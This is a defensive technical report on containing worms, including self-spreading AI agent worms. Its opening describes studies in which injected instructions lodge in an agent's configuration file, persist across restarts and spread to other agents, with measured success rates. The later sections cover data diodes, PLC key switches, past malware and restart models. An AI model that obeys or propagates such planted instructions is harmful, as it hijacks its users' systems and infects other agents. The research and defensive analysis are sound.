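*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested self-spreading instructions on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program with more than 40,000 active installations. Instructions from outside could end up in an agent's configuration file, and the agent then passed them to other agents during ordinary conversation. The instructions lodged in the file, took effect and spread in 63% of 2,250 trials, with rates from 40% to 84% depending on the language model. In all 90 trials in a separate set, the instructions were still in the file after the agent had restarted five times.

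This used fixed instructions and did not choose new attacks, so it was not an AI worm in the sense used here. The result is still relevant to persistence, because an AI worm could leave text in the same files. The tests were easier for the attacker than real use would be. Zhang and colleagues note that real channels carry much more traffic and that people might notice a strange request to change a configuration.

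The researchers tried warning the agent by adding security rules that OpenClaw's users had published. The strictest set lowered the attack's success rate on four models from 65% to 37%. The rules were in the same file as the malicious instructions, and the model often gave both equal weight.

Controls outside the model worked better, but their effect depended on what they restricted. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) tested similar instructions on three unnamed agent programs and tried different permissions on one of them.

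| Restriction on the agent | Did the instructions persist? | Did they spread? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | In 79% of trials | In 76% of trials | Zhang and colleagues |
| Few or no system commands allowed | In 75% | In 70% | Zhang and colleagues |
| All file changes discarded after the session | Never | Never | Zhang and colleagues |
| No writing to files | No | Yes | Zha and Wang |
| No sending of messages | Yes | No | Zha and Wang |

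Limiting commands stopped the harmful action that the instructions called for. But agents that seemed healthy went on infecting others, because OpenClaw edits files through a separate function.

The two studies differ on whether preventing lasting changes to files also prevents spread, probably because the instructions in *AgentWorm* relied on the altered configuration file to make the agent pass them on. In Zha and Wang's test, an agent could apparently repeat instructions it had just read without saving them first. Making files read-only should therefore stop instructions from persisting in them, but defenders can't rely on this to stop the spread.

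Few users seem to have turned on the setting that worked best, which discards the agent's file changes. Zhang and colleagues examined 82 OpenClaw configuration files published on GitHub. None turned this setting on, though 51 required a login to reach the agent. Published files are not a random sample, and more careful users may be less likely to publish theirs.

Making all of an agent's files read-only would make some agents much less useful. An agent that reviews one document at a time could work well without lasting memory, but a personal assistant would be little help if it forgot every appointment and preference overnight. Zhang and colleagues measured how often infection succeeded when the agent's changes were discarded, but not how well the agent then did its job.

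Zha and Wang propose sealing the files that define the agent's identity and rules, so that only a signed update from an administrator could change them. These files seldom change, so an owner could reasonably put them on write-protected storage. The agent could still suggest new memories, but they would go into a separate store that it does not load automatically. A program outside the model would admit a memory only if it had an approved format, source and scope, a low level of authority and an expiry date. The program could admit a birthday, for example, but not an instruction to forward every message.

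The proposal also restricts what the agent can do after reading outside text, such as an email or a web page. The agent could still summarise and analyse, but it would need approval to send messages or change lasting files. This addresses the kinds of spread that read-only files don't prevent. It could also be a serious nuisance, since most of an assistant's work is reading messages and acting on them.

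Zha and Wang prove that their rules stop the cycle of saving, rereading and acting if the controlling program monitors every relevant read and action and always correctly tracks which text is untrusted. In their tests on one agent program, the rules blocked every attack they had demonstrated, and they report that ordinary work continued. They have not published how much the rules slow an agent down, and they concede that the stricter memory may be less expressive. Their design is more promising than locking everything, but there is little evidence that agents stay useful under it.

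### Write-once backups

Write-once storage is easier to use for backups, because a backup should not change once it is made. It is also called WORM storage, for "write once, read many", a name unrelated to computer worms. It includes recordable discs and special tape cartridges. Many cloud companies also offer storage that prevents files from being deleted before a set date, but the provider's software enforces this rule.

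Write-protected backups leave the owner with a copy to restore if an attacker tries to delete or encrypt the backups before attacking the main system, as ransomware groups often do. They don't stop a worm from entering, spreading or stealing data, because none of these involves changing old backups.

Read-only storage may also preserve the infection. Suppose a company makes a read-only backup every night, a worm enters on day 10 and somebody notices on day 40. The 30 backups made since day 10 may all contain the worm, and the company can't remove it from them because they can't be changed. The company has to go back to day 9 and lose a month's work, or restore newer data and risk bringing back the worm. If it keeps backups for only 30 days, the clean ones may already be gone.

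Keeping programs and data separate makes this choice easier, because the company can reinstall its programs from clean read-only media and take only the data from the backup. This works well for photographs or meter readings, but less well for an agent's memory files, because those files may themselves be the infection.

### Key switches on industrial controllers

The key switch on many programmable logic controllers (PLCs) is a physical write switch already widely used in industry. *Value of PLC Key Switch Monitoring to Keep Critical Systems More Secure*, from the industrial security company Dragos, explains what the switch's positions mean on two common product lines.

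| Key position | Triconex safety controllers | Rockwell Logix controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Run | Runs the program and normally rejects outside changes | Runs the program and blocks edits to it |
| Remote | Accepts new values, but not a new program | Lets an engineer edit the program over the network |
| Program | Accepts a new program | Stops the program and accepts edits |

Rockwell Automation's *Change the Operation Mode* says that the Run position on its controllers also blocks firmware updates. MITRE's *Operating Mode Restriction* advises leaving the key in an appropriate position, "e.g., run or remote", and taking it out when nobody needs it. On a Rockwell controller, however, the Remote position leaves the program open to change, so only Run is suitable for protection against a worm.

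The best-known attack in which the position of the key switch mattered hit a petrochemical plant in the Middle East in 2017. The malware, called TRITON, TRISIS or HatMan, targeted Schneider Electric's Triconex safety controllers, which shut a plant down when a reading such as pressure or temperature becomes dangerous. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), the attackers moved from the office network through the control network to the safety system. The US government has attributed the malware to a Russian state research institute.

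The controllers' keys had been left in the Program position while the plant was operating. Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (December 2017) concluded that the Run position would have prevented arbitrary changes to the control logic and made manipulation much less likely. In its later article on key switches, Dragos wrote that the attack would not have succeeded with the keys in Run.

The attackers did not achieve whatever they had planned. Bugs in the malware caused an anomaly, several controllers detected it, and the plant shut down safely in August. An investigation then uncovered the malware. The FBI judged that the malware could have caused serious damage and deaths if the plant had become unsafe while the attackers controlled the safety system.

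Turning the key back to Run afterwards would not have removed the attackers. CISA's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019) reports that an infected controller accepted the malware's commands whatever the key's position. This suggests that the controller's firmware, rather than the switch itself, enforced the key's setting, so malware that had altered the running firmware could bypass it. On such a controller, the key is a weaker barrier than a switch wired to a flash chip's write-protect pin. It can keep malware out only if it is in the right position before the attack.

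The altered firmware existed only in the controller's working memory, and CISA found that a full reset would erase it, but a safety controller may run for a very long time without a reset. Schneider Electric fixed the flaw in a version released in June 2018, although the FBI warned in 2022 that older versions were still in use.

TRITON did not spread by itself, so the case is evidence about the switch rather than about worms. Dragos thought the malware would be hard to reuse at other plants because each safety system is different. The same controllers would also have been open to reprogramming by an AI worm that reached the network.

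Attacks on PLCs continued in 2026. In April, the FBI and CISA's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) warned that attackers linked to Iran had disrupted Rockwell controllers in several sectors. The controllers were reachable from the internet, and the attackers had interfered with their project files, which contain the control program. In July the FBI and CISA added Schneider Electric and Siemens controllers to the list of targets. They also told Rockwell's customers to put the physical mode switch in the run position.

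The switch is especially valuable when a flaw has no patch. Tenable's *Coordinated "cyberattack" on U.S. water utilities* notes that the same attackers had exploited a critical flaw in how Rockwell's Logix controllers check who is connecting, and that Rockwell has no patch for it. A key in the Run position blocks changes to the program even if the attacker gets past the login. It may not stop an attacker from changing target values, which operators often need to send to a running controller, or from manipulating the data on operators' screens, which these attackers had also done.

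It is unclear how often plants leave the key in an unsafe position. The trade magazine Efficient Plant (2024) reports, without giving a figure, that people "routinely" leave it in Program or Remote for convenience. With the key in Run, an engineer has to walk to the cabinet before making even a small change.

A plant can easily find its own figure, since many controllers can report the position of their switch. The FBI recommends regular audits of the physical keys and an alarm on the operators' screens whenever a safety controller is in Program. Dragos suggests an alarm for Remote as well and describes how engineers can build the check into the controller's own program, though it admits that an intruder might disable it. Some controllers have no switch, and for these the coding guidance reproduced by Instrumentation Tools recommends at least a password in the engineering software. A worm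 that has taken over the engineer's workstation cannot turn a physical key, but it may be able to steal that password.

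## Data diodes and one-way networks

A single data diode on the link between two networks can block attacks through that link on every machine behind it, whereas a key switch protects only one controller, and only while somebody leaves it in the right position.

### One fibre and no way back

An ordinary fibre-optic link has two light paths, one for each direction, with a transmitter and a receiver at each end. A data diode has only one, from a transmitter on the sending side to a receiver on the other, so software on the receiving side cannot send anything back.

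*Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (Story and den Besten, 2026) describes a diode built from two media converters, small boxes that convert signals between electrical network cable and optical fibre. Ethernet equipment negotiates with the device at the other end before it sends any data, and a diode allows no answer. Story and den Besten therefore split the sender's light and fed part of it back into the sender's own receiver, so that the negotiation could succeed. The rest went to the receiving converter, which still had a transmitter, so they covered the transmitter's port with electrical tape. In the more usual arrangement, described in Niedermaier's teaching notes *Data Diodes* (2026), the receiving side has no transmitter.

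A firewall can also restrict traffic to one direction, but it relies on software rules, which an administrator can set wrongly and malware can change by exploiting a flaw in the firewall. A data diode has no return light path for a wrong setting or malware to open. Niedermaier states that software attacks cannot bypass a data diode. That is true of the fibre but too strong for a whole installation, which includes a computer on each side and any other connections the network may have.

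### Protocols that expect a reply

Most network traffic uses TCP, a protocol that requires both computers to send messages. They exchange opening messages before any data moves, then the receiver acknowledges what arrives and the sender repeats anything unacknowledged. Across a diode, the first opening message gets no reply, so the connection fails. The sender also normally needs a reply to find the receiver's hardware address on a local network, so Story and den Besten entered the address by hand.

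UDP, a simple network protocol, sends data without waiting for a reply. Some video streams and log messages use it, so they can cross a diode almost unchanged. Other traffic needs a proxy, a computer that stands in for the one across the diode, on each side. *How Data Diodes Secure Critical Government Networks*, by Owl Cyber Defense, which sells diodes, describes this arrangement.

Data diodes are often used to copy a historian, the database in which a plant records temperatures, pressures and other readings. The historian opens an ordinary TCP connection to the sending proxy, which acknowledges each message as the real destination would. The sending proxy then passes the contents through the diode in a one-way format. The receiving proxy opens a new TCP connection to a second historian and copies the readings into it. Office staff query this second historian, and their queries never reach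 the plant.

Vendors often call the combination of diode and proxies a unidirectional gateway. Waterfall Security's *Data Diode and Unidirectional Gateways*, also a vendor's page, quotes NIST's definition, in which the hardware physically cannot send anything back and the software copies databases and imitates servers.

The acknowledgement that the plant's historian receives shows only that its data reached the sending proxy. If the receiving computer has failed, the historian may go on recording successful deliveries. According to the manual for Cogent DataHub, a commercial program for moving industrial data, everything sent between a receiver's failure and the sender's next periodic refresh is lost. An operator who notices the gap can have the sender resend data from an earlier point, though this creates some duplicates.

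### Replacing lost data without being asked

The receiver cannot request a missing packet (a small block of data sent as a unit), so the sender has to include enough extra data in advance to make up for losses. The simplest way is to send everything twice. This works poorly if the two copies are sent one right after the other, because packets tend to go missing in clusters.

Suppose a sender transmits three packets, A, B and C, twice each, and the link loses the second, third and fourth transmissions. If the order is A A B B C C, both copies of B are lost, but if it is A B C A B C, one copy of each packet survives. Story and den Besten's program pydiode uses the second order. It sends each group of 100 packets twice and can recover from the loss of up to 100 packets in a row.

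Forward error correction needs less extra data. To protect the numbers 12 and 34, for example, a sender can also send their sum, 46. If any one of the three numbers is lost, the receiver can calculate it from the other two. Real programs use more elaborate codes that can recover many lost packets in a block, but they fail if too many are lost.

Story and den Besten tested four programs by sending 125 megabytes of random data between two small Linux computers, 10,000 times for each configuration. They counted a transfer as a success only if the data received exactly matched the data sent.

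| Program | Extra data | Successful transfers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| netcat | None | 93.89% | 2.07 s |
| UDPcast, at full speed | None | 78.79% | 1.61 s |
| UDPcast, at up to 750 megabits per second | 32 repair packets for every 128 data packets | 100% | 3.98 s |
| lidi | 2% | 99.29% | 1.11 s |
| lidi | 50% | 100% | 1.61 s |
| pydiode, at full speed | None | 99.62% | 1.21 s |
| pydiode, at full speed | Everything sent twice | 100% | 2.35 s |

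The fibre itself caused little of the packet loss. In tests with a minimal program on Linux, 99.99% of the lost packets had reached the receiving computer but found its buffer full, because the program collecting them was too slow. A receiver that spends more time on error correction may therefore lose more packets. Slowing the sender did not always help. With one version of the receiving program, 99.61% of transfers succeeded at full speed, but only 33% succeeded when the sender was limited to 500 megabits per second. Engineers therefore have to test the computers and software that a site will use.

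By a common statistical rule, ten thousand successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of about 3 in 10,000. At that failure rate, a plant that sent one such file every minute, or 1,440 a day, could lose a file roughly every two days. At netcat's measured failure rate, it would lose about 88 a day. The receiver can detect a damaged file by comparing it with a fingerprint sent at the end, as pydiode does, but it can't notify the sender, so somebody has to notice the alarm and arrange for the file to be sent again.

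These appear to be the only independent measurements of their kind, although one of the programs was the testers' own. Story and den Besten note that commercial vendors publish no reliability data. The vendor of *SINA OneWay H*, a diode in a NATO product catalogue, claims "error-free data transfer" in its brochure. The tests measured reliability rather than security, since nobody tried to attack the link.

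### Outward-only links

A power station or waterworks usually needs to send readings out and faces more risk from incoming data, so an outward-only diode suits it. This follows the Biba model of data integrity: if a trusted system can receive nothing from less trusted ones, they cannot corrupt it. *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (2021) applies this to the older systems that monitor and control electricity grids. It explains that newer grid computers could use the readings, but a compromised one could not send false commands back through the diode.

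A worm on the office network therefore cannot enter the plant through that link, whether it is an AI worm or WannaCry, and even if it exploits a flaw that nobody has yet reported or patched. Story and den Besten note that attackers have tended to save such flaws for valuable targets because the flaws were scarce, and that AI is now speeding up their discovery. More organisations may soon face attacks that used to be reserved for use against governments and armies.

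The diode gives less protection if the worm gets into the plant by another route. The worm can then move between the plant's machines, stop equipment or encrypt files. It can also send stolen data out through the diode, which allows outbound traffic, and it may infect a machine outside if the program receiving the plant's data has a flaw.

The worm cannot receive anything from outside, however. Malware that relies on an operator's commands would never get them. Most copies of the Toronto worm depended on a model running elsewhere, and they would get no responses from it. An AI worm that carries its own model needs no operator, but it does need a machine inside the plant that can run the model. Without one, the copies could only repeat attacks that the model had already written. This is an advantage of the diode against AI worms in particular, although nobody has tested it. An owner who installs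 a GPU server behind the diode, perhaps to analyse the plant's data, may lose this advantage.

### Inward-only links

Armies and intelligence agencies instead want to bring information into a secret network and let none out. *SINA OneWay H*, for example, can carry unclassified data from the internet to a network that handles SECRET material. The corresponding theory is the Bell–LaPadula model of confidentiality. If nothing can leave the secret network, its contents stay secret even after an attacker takes over every computer on it.

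The model does not ensure that the computers will keep working. An inward-only link lets in hostile files along with useful ones, and a hostile file can exploit a flaw in the program that opens it. A worm that enters this way can spread and destroy data, but it cannot send secrets or other findings to its makers through the link.

Malware on an unfamiliar network used to be seriously handicapped when it lost contact with its operators. They might still send commands inwards, but they could not see the results. A worm with a local model can examine the results itself. Secret networks may also have the powerful computers that such a worm needs, so an inward-only diode is a weaker defence against it there than an outward-only diode is at a small waterworks.

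| What the worm tries to do through the link | Outward-only | Inward-only |
|---|---|---|
| Enter from outside | Blocked | Possible, if a program inside has a flaw |
| Spread from inside to outside | Possible, if a program outside has a flaw | Blocked |
| Send stolen data out | Possible | Blocked |
| Consult a model or operator outside | Blocked, because no answer can arrive | Blocked, because no question can leave |

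Neither kind of diode affects what a worm does among machines on the same side of it.

### The 2026 guidance on industrial networks

In January 2026, agencies from seven countries recommended one-way links for industrial networks in *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) led the work, with partners in Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United States. The agencies present their eight principles as goals, not minimum requirements.

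The guidance says the industrial network should start every connection itself, so that it has no open ports for outsiders to find. This makes the network harder to attack, but data can still flow both ways once a connection is open, so a worm that controls the server at the other end can put hostile content in the replies. The guidance also recommends letting data travel only outwards wherever possible. An owner can do this in software, with UDP and suitable network rules, and the NCSC suggests hardware for high-threat or high-risk sites.

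For plant readings, the agencies recommend the two-historian arrangement, with the copy in a buffer network (often called a DMZ) between the plant and the office. Office systems should prove their identity before querying the copy. The agencies also see a use for inward-only diodes in carrying logs and recordings of network traffic, which are hard to inspect for malware, into an isolated network where security staff study them.

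A data diode gives assurance that data flows in only one direction, and a configuration mistake cannot restore the return path. It does not make the data safe. The NCSC specifically advises against fitting one diode in each direction and leaving software on the trusted side to handle whatever comes in, an arrangement that recreates a two-way connection.

The last principle asks every operator to prepare and regularly test a plan for isolating the plant during an attack. How selective the plan can be depends on the network:

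- **A flat network**, or one with few internal barriers, may have to lose all its outside connections at once.
- **A network with separate controlled services** can cut off one of them. If a supplier's computers are infected, for instance, the operator can suspend that supplier's access and leave the others connected.
- **A network with one-way hardware** may be able to keep its diode links running while it cuts everything else.

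The third option, an outward-only diode, matters most in a large outbreak. A grid operator needs readings from its power stations, and losing them could itself be dangerous. With the diode, the readings can continue while a worm spreads through the office network. The NCSC adds that the people receiving the data may need to check that the values fall within their expected ranges, since the plant might already be infected.

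### One-way links in US nuclear rules

Nuclear power plants are among the main users of data diodes, according to Story and den Besten. A US federal regulation issued in 2009 requires every plant to protect the digital systems that safety, security and emergency preparedness depend on. Each plant must have a cybersecurity plan that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has approved.

The regulation sets the aim but not the method, so it does not itself require one-way links. Two guides describe acceptable methods. The NRC published Regulatory Guide 5.71 in January 2010, and NRC's *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2023) announced a revision. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's policy organisation, produced the other guide, NEI 08-09. According to NRC OIG's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026), from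 the regulator's inspector general, 54 of the country's 55 operating plants based their plans on NEI 08-09 and one on Regulatory Guide 5.71.

In a 2022 draft of the revised guide, the NRC describes one acceptable design with five concentric levels of security, with the systems that keep the reactor safe in the innermost, Level 4. In this design, data may flow only outwards from Level 4 to Level 3 and from Level 3 to Level 2. The NRC prefers to enforce this with hardware, using a transmitter at the more secure level and a receiver at the less secure one.

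NEI 08-09, a template the NRC accepts, is less strict. It requires a plant to describe its own levels and explain how it enforces the boundaries between them. One of its two worked examples places a diode or an air gap (no connection at all) between Levels 3 and 2 but allows a firewall between Levels 4 and 3. The other isolates the safety systems with diodes or air gaps and permits firewalls around the security systems. A plant can therefore follow the rules with a diode at only one boundary, or with none if it has an air gap there.

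According to the NRC draft, a data diode alone does not provide adequate protection, and attackers can get round one through suppliers, portable media, wireless links or physical access. The plant also needs ways to detect an unauthorised change behind the diode and recover from it.

Inspections offer some evidence of how well plants carry out their plans. From January 2022 to September 2025, inspectors recorded 339 deficiencies involving 73 different security controls. Some plants blamed unclear guidance and inconsistent interpretation by inspectors. NRC OIG agreed that the guidance lacked detail, but the auditors still judged the inspection programme fundamentally robust. The count covers every kind of security control, from training to documentation, so it does not measure how often diodes fail. It does show that a heavily regulated industry still had trouble with the measures surrounding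 diodes, even with on-site inspections every two years. From 2026, inspections will take place every three years.

### Failures at the diode

A data diode could let data flow the wrong way if somebody installed it backwards, connected a return fibre, or bought a product that was not one-way. An owner can check the cables by looking at them, but cannot check a firewall's software that way. A sealed commercial box is harder to check, so its buyer has to rely on the manufacturer or an independent laboratory.

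The software on either side of the diode is a more likely weakness, because it has to interpret whatever it receives. The direction of the diode determines how much a flaw matters. In an outward-only system, the receiving proxy is outside the plant, so an attacker who takes it over can falsify or block the readings but gains no access to the machinery. In an inward-only system, the receiving proxy is inside the protected network and handles data from untrusted sources, so a flaw there can let a worm in.

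Line counts give a rough idea of how much code someone has to inspect to verify that an inward-only link is safe. Story and den Besten counted 1,887 lines in pydiode and 7,709 in UDPcast. The program lidi has 3,592 lines of its own but relies on third-party components with another 887,355. Line counts are a poor measure of security, since languages differ in the mistakes they allow. Rust, the language lidi is written in, prevents some common kinds.

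A diode that works correctly can still pass hostile or false data. A worm inside a plant might alter the readings before they leave, and the diode would deliver the altered values. People outside could then see normal readings while the equipment was being damaged.

### Routes around the diode

A 2018 addendum to NEI 08-09, published by the NRC, lists five routes an attack can take to a critical system: wired connections, wireless connections, portable media, suppliers and physical access. A data diode closes only the wired route, and only on the cable where it is installed.

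A second cable that bypasses the diode can undo its protection without anyone noticing. Plants acquire connections over decades, and drawings do not always record them. NEI 08-09 therefore calls for staff to walk through the plant and trace each critical system's cables to their ends, looking for unrecorded connections. Radio links are harder to find this way. The NCSC warns that an unsecured radio link inside an industrial network may not appear on the network's diagrams, even though it is part of the network's edge.

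Operators install some wireless connections deliberately and for good reason. InfraShield (2026), a consultancy that works for nuclear operators, describes a project at the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas, where staff have to check about 170 places in the pipework for trapped gas, which takes around 200 climbs a year. Wireless ultrasonic sensors, initially at 50 places, would save many of the climbs and reduce workers' exposure to radiation. The plant classified the sensors as outside its critical systems. Such a sensor weakens the diode only if a path leads from it to the systems that the diode protects, and each added device makes it harder to be sure that no such path exists.

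Remote access is another deliberate exception. Suppliers often insist on it so that they can diagnose faults without travelling. In the NCSC's example, a contractor uses a VPN, an encrypted connection over the internet, to reach one machine on a flat plant network. The contractor can then reach every other machine on that network. A worm on the contractor's laptop would have the same access, even with a diode on the office link.

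Engineers also bring laptops into the plant and plug them straight into controllers for programming or testing, often after using the same laptops elsewhere. The NRC draft therefore includes maintenance laptops in the regulation's scope, even when they have no permanent connection to the plant.

### Stuxnet and removable media

Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, is the best-known malware to have reached an isolated industrial network. It damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz by reprogramming their Siemens controllers. It could travel on USB drives and then spread over local networks. A Windows flaw, which Microsoft patched in August 2010, let it run as soon as someone displayed an infected drive's contents. Accounts differ on who first carried the worm into the plant.

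A diode on the Natanz plant's network connection would not have stopped Stuxnet from entering on a USB drive. Cutting the worm off from its operators would not have stopped it either, because they had built the whole attack into it beforehand, which required detailed knowledge of the plant's equipment. An AI worm carrying its own model could try to work out some of these details after it arrived, if it found a computer there able to run the model.

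Stuxnet also showed the plant's operators normal readings it had recorded earlier, while the centrifuges ran at harmful speeds. An outward-only diode would have transmitted those readings just as it would genuine ones.

Many sites now require staff to scan every drive at a dedicated computer, or kiosk, before taking it inside. But the kiosk connects to every drive, and NEI (2018) warns that an attacker who compromised it could use it as a route to critical systems. A scanner that looks for known malware may also miss code that a language model has written for one target.

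Software updates raise the same difficulty because a plant has to let them in. For equipment behind a diode, the NRC draft calls for several different measures to ensure that an update contains no known malware and that nobody alters it on the way. Checking the manufacturer's signature helps detect changes made on the way, but not tampering that happened before the manufacturer signed the update.

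### Work that needs both directions

Some functions cannot run over a one-way link. An engineer cannot control a pump through an outward-only diode, and a supplier cannot log in to repair a fault. Patches, new malware signatures and replacement certificates have to come in by another route, usually on portable media. A plant can send its backups out through the diode but cannot restore them through it.

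Remote attestation has a similar problem, because a verifier outside the plant cannot send in the random number that each report must contain. The owner has to put the verifier inside the protected network, where it can send its results out through the diode.

Slow patching is less dangerous behind an outward-only diode than on an ordinary network, because a worm outside cannot use the link to reach unpatched machines, but the diode doesn't reduce the danger once a worm has come in on a laptop. The Toronto worm used flaws that were only weeks old, and a plant that updates its machines twice a year would leave many such flaws unpatched.

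Content-checking gateways, which governments call cross-domain solutions, are one partial answer. They let data travel in both directions but inspect it at each layer and accept only what fits a strict description. A gateway for a waterworks might accept only a pump number from 1 to 8 followed by a pressure from 0 to 6 bar. The NCSC also recommends decoding any encoded fields and checking their contents.

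The inspecting program could have a flaw that a hostile message exploits, so the NCSC does not count a diode followed by software checks as a cross-domain solution. It expects hardware to verify at least the structure of untrusted content before any software on the trusted side reads it. A simple circuit that compares each message with a fixed pattern gives malware very little to attack.

Such a gateway works best for short messages in a rigid format. It can reject a pressure value of 60 bar if that is outside the set limits, but it will pass a value of 5 bar that is within them, even if 5 bar is wrong at that moment. Documents and free text are harder to check, especially if an AI agent will read them, because it may take ordinary words as an instruction.

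The other partial answer is to open a two-way connection only when somebody needs it. The NCSC calls this just-in-time access and advises routing outside users through an intermediary computer in the buffer network, which identifies them and records what they do. If a supplier needs two hours a month, the connection is closed more than 99% of the time. The risk falls by a smaller proportion, because a worm already on the supplier's computer can try to get in whenever the connection opens. The Toronto worm took about five days to reach half of a network full of weak machines, so it would have had little time to spread through the connection in two hours. But a copy that had established itself on one machine inside could carry on after the connection closed.

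## Restarting into a clean state and being infected again

If a machine's storage is write-protected, restarting the machine removes a copy of the worm that exists only in memory. The machine then starts from clean code, but that code still contains the flaw that let the worm in, and write protection makes the flaw harder to patch. The value of a restart therefore depends on how long the machine stays clean afterwards. Several past worms ran only in memory, and researchers measured how some of them came back.

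### Worms that lived only in memory

The Code Red worm infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours on 19 July 2001, according to Moore, Shannon and Brown's *Code-Red*. The worm used a flaw in Microsoft's web server software that Microsoft had patched three weeks earlier. Restarting a machine removed the worm but not the flaw. CAIDA, an American centre that measures internet traffic, reports in *Code-Red Worms* that attacks were so frequent that day that many machines were infected while their owners were installing the patch. It would have been safer to disconnect the machine, restart it and patch it before reconnecting.

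Code Red stopped spreading on the 20th of each month and began again on the 1st. On 1 August it infected about 275,000 addresses, fewer than in July, and Moore and colleagues think this was because some owners had patched their machines. The worm read the date from each machine's clock, so a few machines with the wrong date may have kept spreading it between the 20th and the 1st.

The number of infected machines rose at about 8 am local time and fell in the evening, when people switched off their office computers. Switching off erased Code Red, so it presumably infected many of the same machines again each morning. The evidence is clearest for the first three days of August, because on 4 August an unrelated worm that survived restarts, CodeRedII, began using the same flaw, and the researchers could not tell the two apart in their monitoring data.

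SQL Slammer, which attacked Microsoft's database software in January 2003, spread much faster. The number of infected machines at first doubled about every 8.5 seconds, and the worm reached most of its roughly 75,000 victims within ten minutes. The whole worm fitted into one UDP packet and needed no reply from its target, so a data diode that let such packets through would have let the worm through in the permitted direction. At Davis-Besse, an Ohio nuclear plant whose reactor was shut down at the time, Slammer came in over a contractor's connection that bypassed the firewall. It disabled a safety display for nearly five hours.

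Mirai appeared in 2016 and infected cameras, routers and other small devices by trying factory-set passwords. Restarting a device removed the original Mirai, but the infection as a whole lasted because there were always other infected devices to spread it. Bursztein's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* gives an early doubling time of 76 minutes. According to eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet* (2017), Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in 20 hours. It then held steady at 200,000 to 300,000 devices, with a peak of 600,000. Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* reports that malware based on Mirai still produced the third most common type of network-layer denial-of-service attack in early 2025.

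### How quickly devices caught Mirai again

In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (2019), Çetin, Gañán and colleagues infected seven devices with Mirai in a laboratory and restarted them. Every restart stopped the malware, although its inactive file remained in one device's storage. The researchers then reconnected each device to the internet and timed how long it stayed clean, repeating the test three times.

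| Device | Average time until reinfection |
|---|---|
| Router | 1 min 50 s |
| Satellite TV receiver | 5 min 35 s |
| Network storage unit 1 | 14 min 35 s |
| Printer | 19 min |
| Network storage unit 3 | 37 min 47 s |
| Network storage unit 2 | 47 min 9 s |
| Camera | Not reinfected within 48 hours |

The camera escaped infection by accident. After one wrong password it refused all logins for 30 minutes, and attacks were so frequent that it stayed locked.

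Real customers fared far better. The researchers followed 97 customers of a European internet provider that had cut off most of their internet access until they dealt with a Mirai infection. Over the next five months, only five showed signs of being infected again. Many had done more than restart their devices. Among 60 customers of the provider who remembered reading its warning, 22 had disconnected a device and 22 had changed a password.

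That does not explain why 74% of another group of 43 customers became clean during 14 days in which the provider did not warn them. Çetin and colleagues counted a customer as clean only if no infection reappeared in the following three weeks. Ordinary restarts could have removed Mirai, but something else must have kept it away, and they found no satisfactory explanation.

The laboratory devices were connected directly to the internet with their factory settings, so the times in the table are close to a worst case. An unpatched machine on a flat plant network with infected neighbours is probably closer to that worst case than to a device in an average home.

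The provider's business customers stayed infected for a median of 198 hours, compared with 66 hours for the households that received no warning. The researchers suspect that businesses restart their equipment less often.

### VPNFilter and the request to restart routers

In May 2018 the FBI asked owners of home and small-office routers around the world to restart them. Malware called VPNFilter had infected hundreds of thousands of routers and storage devices. The US Justice Department explained that a restart erased the malware's second stage, which could steal information and carry out attacks. The first stage survived and could fetch the second again.

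The FBI had obtained a court order to seize an internet domain that the malware's first stage contacted for instructions. After a restart, an infected router would contact the FBI's server instead, revealing its address. The FBI's *Foreign Cyber Actors Target Home and Office Routers and Networked Devices Worldwide* therefore said only that a restart would "temporarily disrupt" the malware and help identify infected devices.

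The number of addresses contacting the server peaked at 14,966 on 24 July 2018, according to Shadowserver (2022), a non-profit organisation that passed the addresses to network owners. Some infected devices still contacted the server in February 2022. The number of addresses barely changed between day and night, which suggests that the devices were routers that nobody switched off. According to Shadowserver's *VPNFilter*, the first stage also listened for direct connections, so the attackers could still control a router without the seized domain. Fully removing the malware required new firmware from the manufacturer.

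If these routers had kept all their code in write-protected storage, a restart would have removed both stages. The attackers could still have returned by their original route, which the FBI did not know at the time.

VPNFilter's successor, Cyclops Blink, survived restarts by installing itself as part of a firmware update. The WatchGuard firewalls it infected checked updates with the same key in every device, so the attackers could make a modified update pass the check. Requiring a signature that only the manufacturer could produce would have blocked that method.

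### How often machines would have to restart

Epidemiologists have a standard model for infections that leave no immunity, in which people who recover can catch the disease again straight away. It also fits machines that restart clean but unpatched. Let *i* be the infected share of the network, *b* the number of new infections that each infected machine causes per day while nearly all the others are clean, and *c* the average number of restarts per machine per day. Then:

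daily change in *i* = *b* × *i* × (1 − *i*) − *c* × *i*

The first part counts new infections. It includes (1 − *i*) because only attacks on clean machines add to the total. The second part counts infected machines that restart.

An infected machine runs for 1/*c* days on average before it restarts, so early in an outbreak it infects *b*/*c* others. The worm dies out if *b*/*c* is below 1. If it is above 1, the worm spreads until new infections and restarts balance, which happens when *b* × (1 − *i*) = *c*, so the infected share *i* settles at 1 − *c*/*b*.

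Suppose that a worm doubles every three days (an invented figure) on a network where nobody restarts anything. Then *b* is (ln 2)/3, or about 0.231 per day. To stop the worm, each machine must restart more than 0.231 times a day on average, or more than once every 4.3 days.

| Average time between restarts | *c* | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.033 | About 86% infected |
| 7 days | 0.143 | About 38% infected |
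| 5 days | 0.2 | About 13% infected |
| 4 days | 0.25 | Dies out, eventually halving about every 37 days |
| 1 day | 1 | Dies out, eventually halving about every 22 hours |

An operator who restarts machines once a month would therefore gain very little. Restarting every four days would be enough in theory, but the last infections would take months to disappear.

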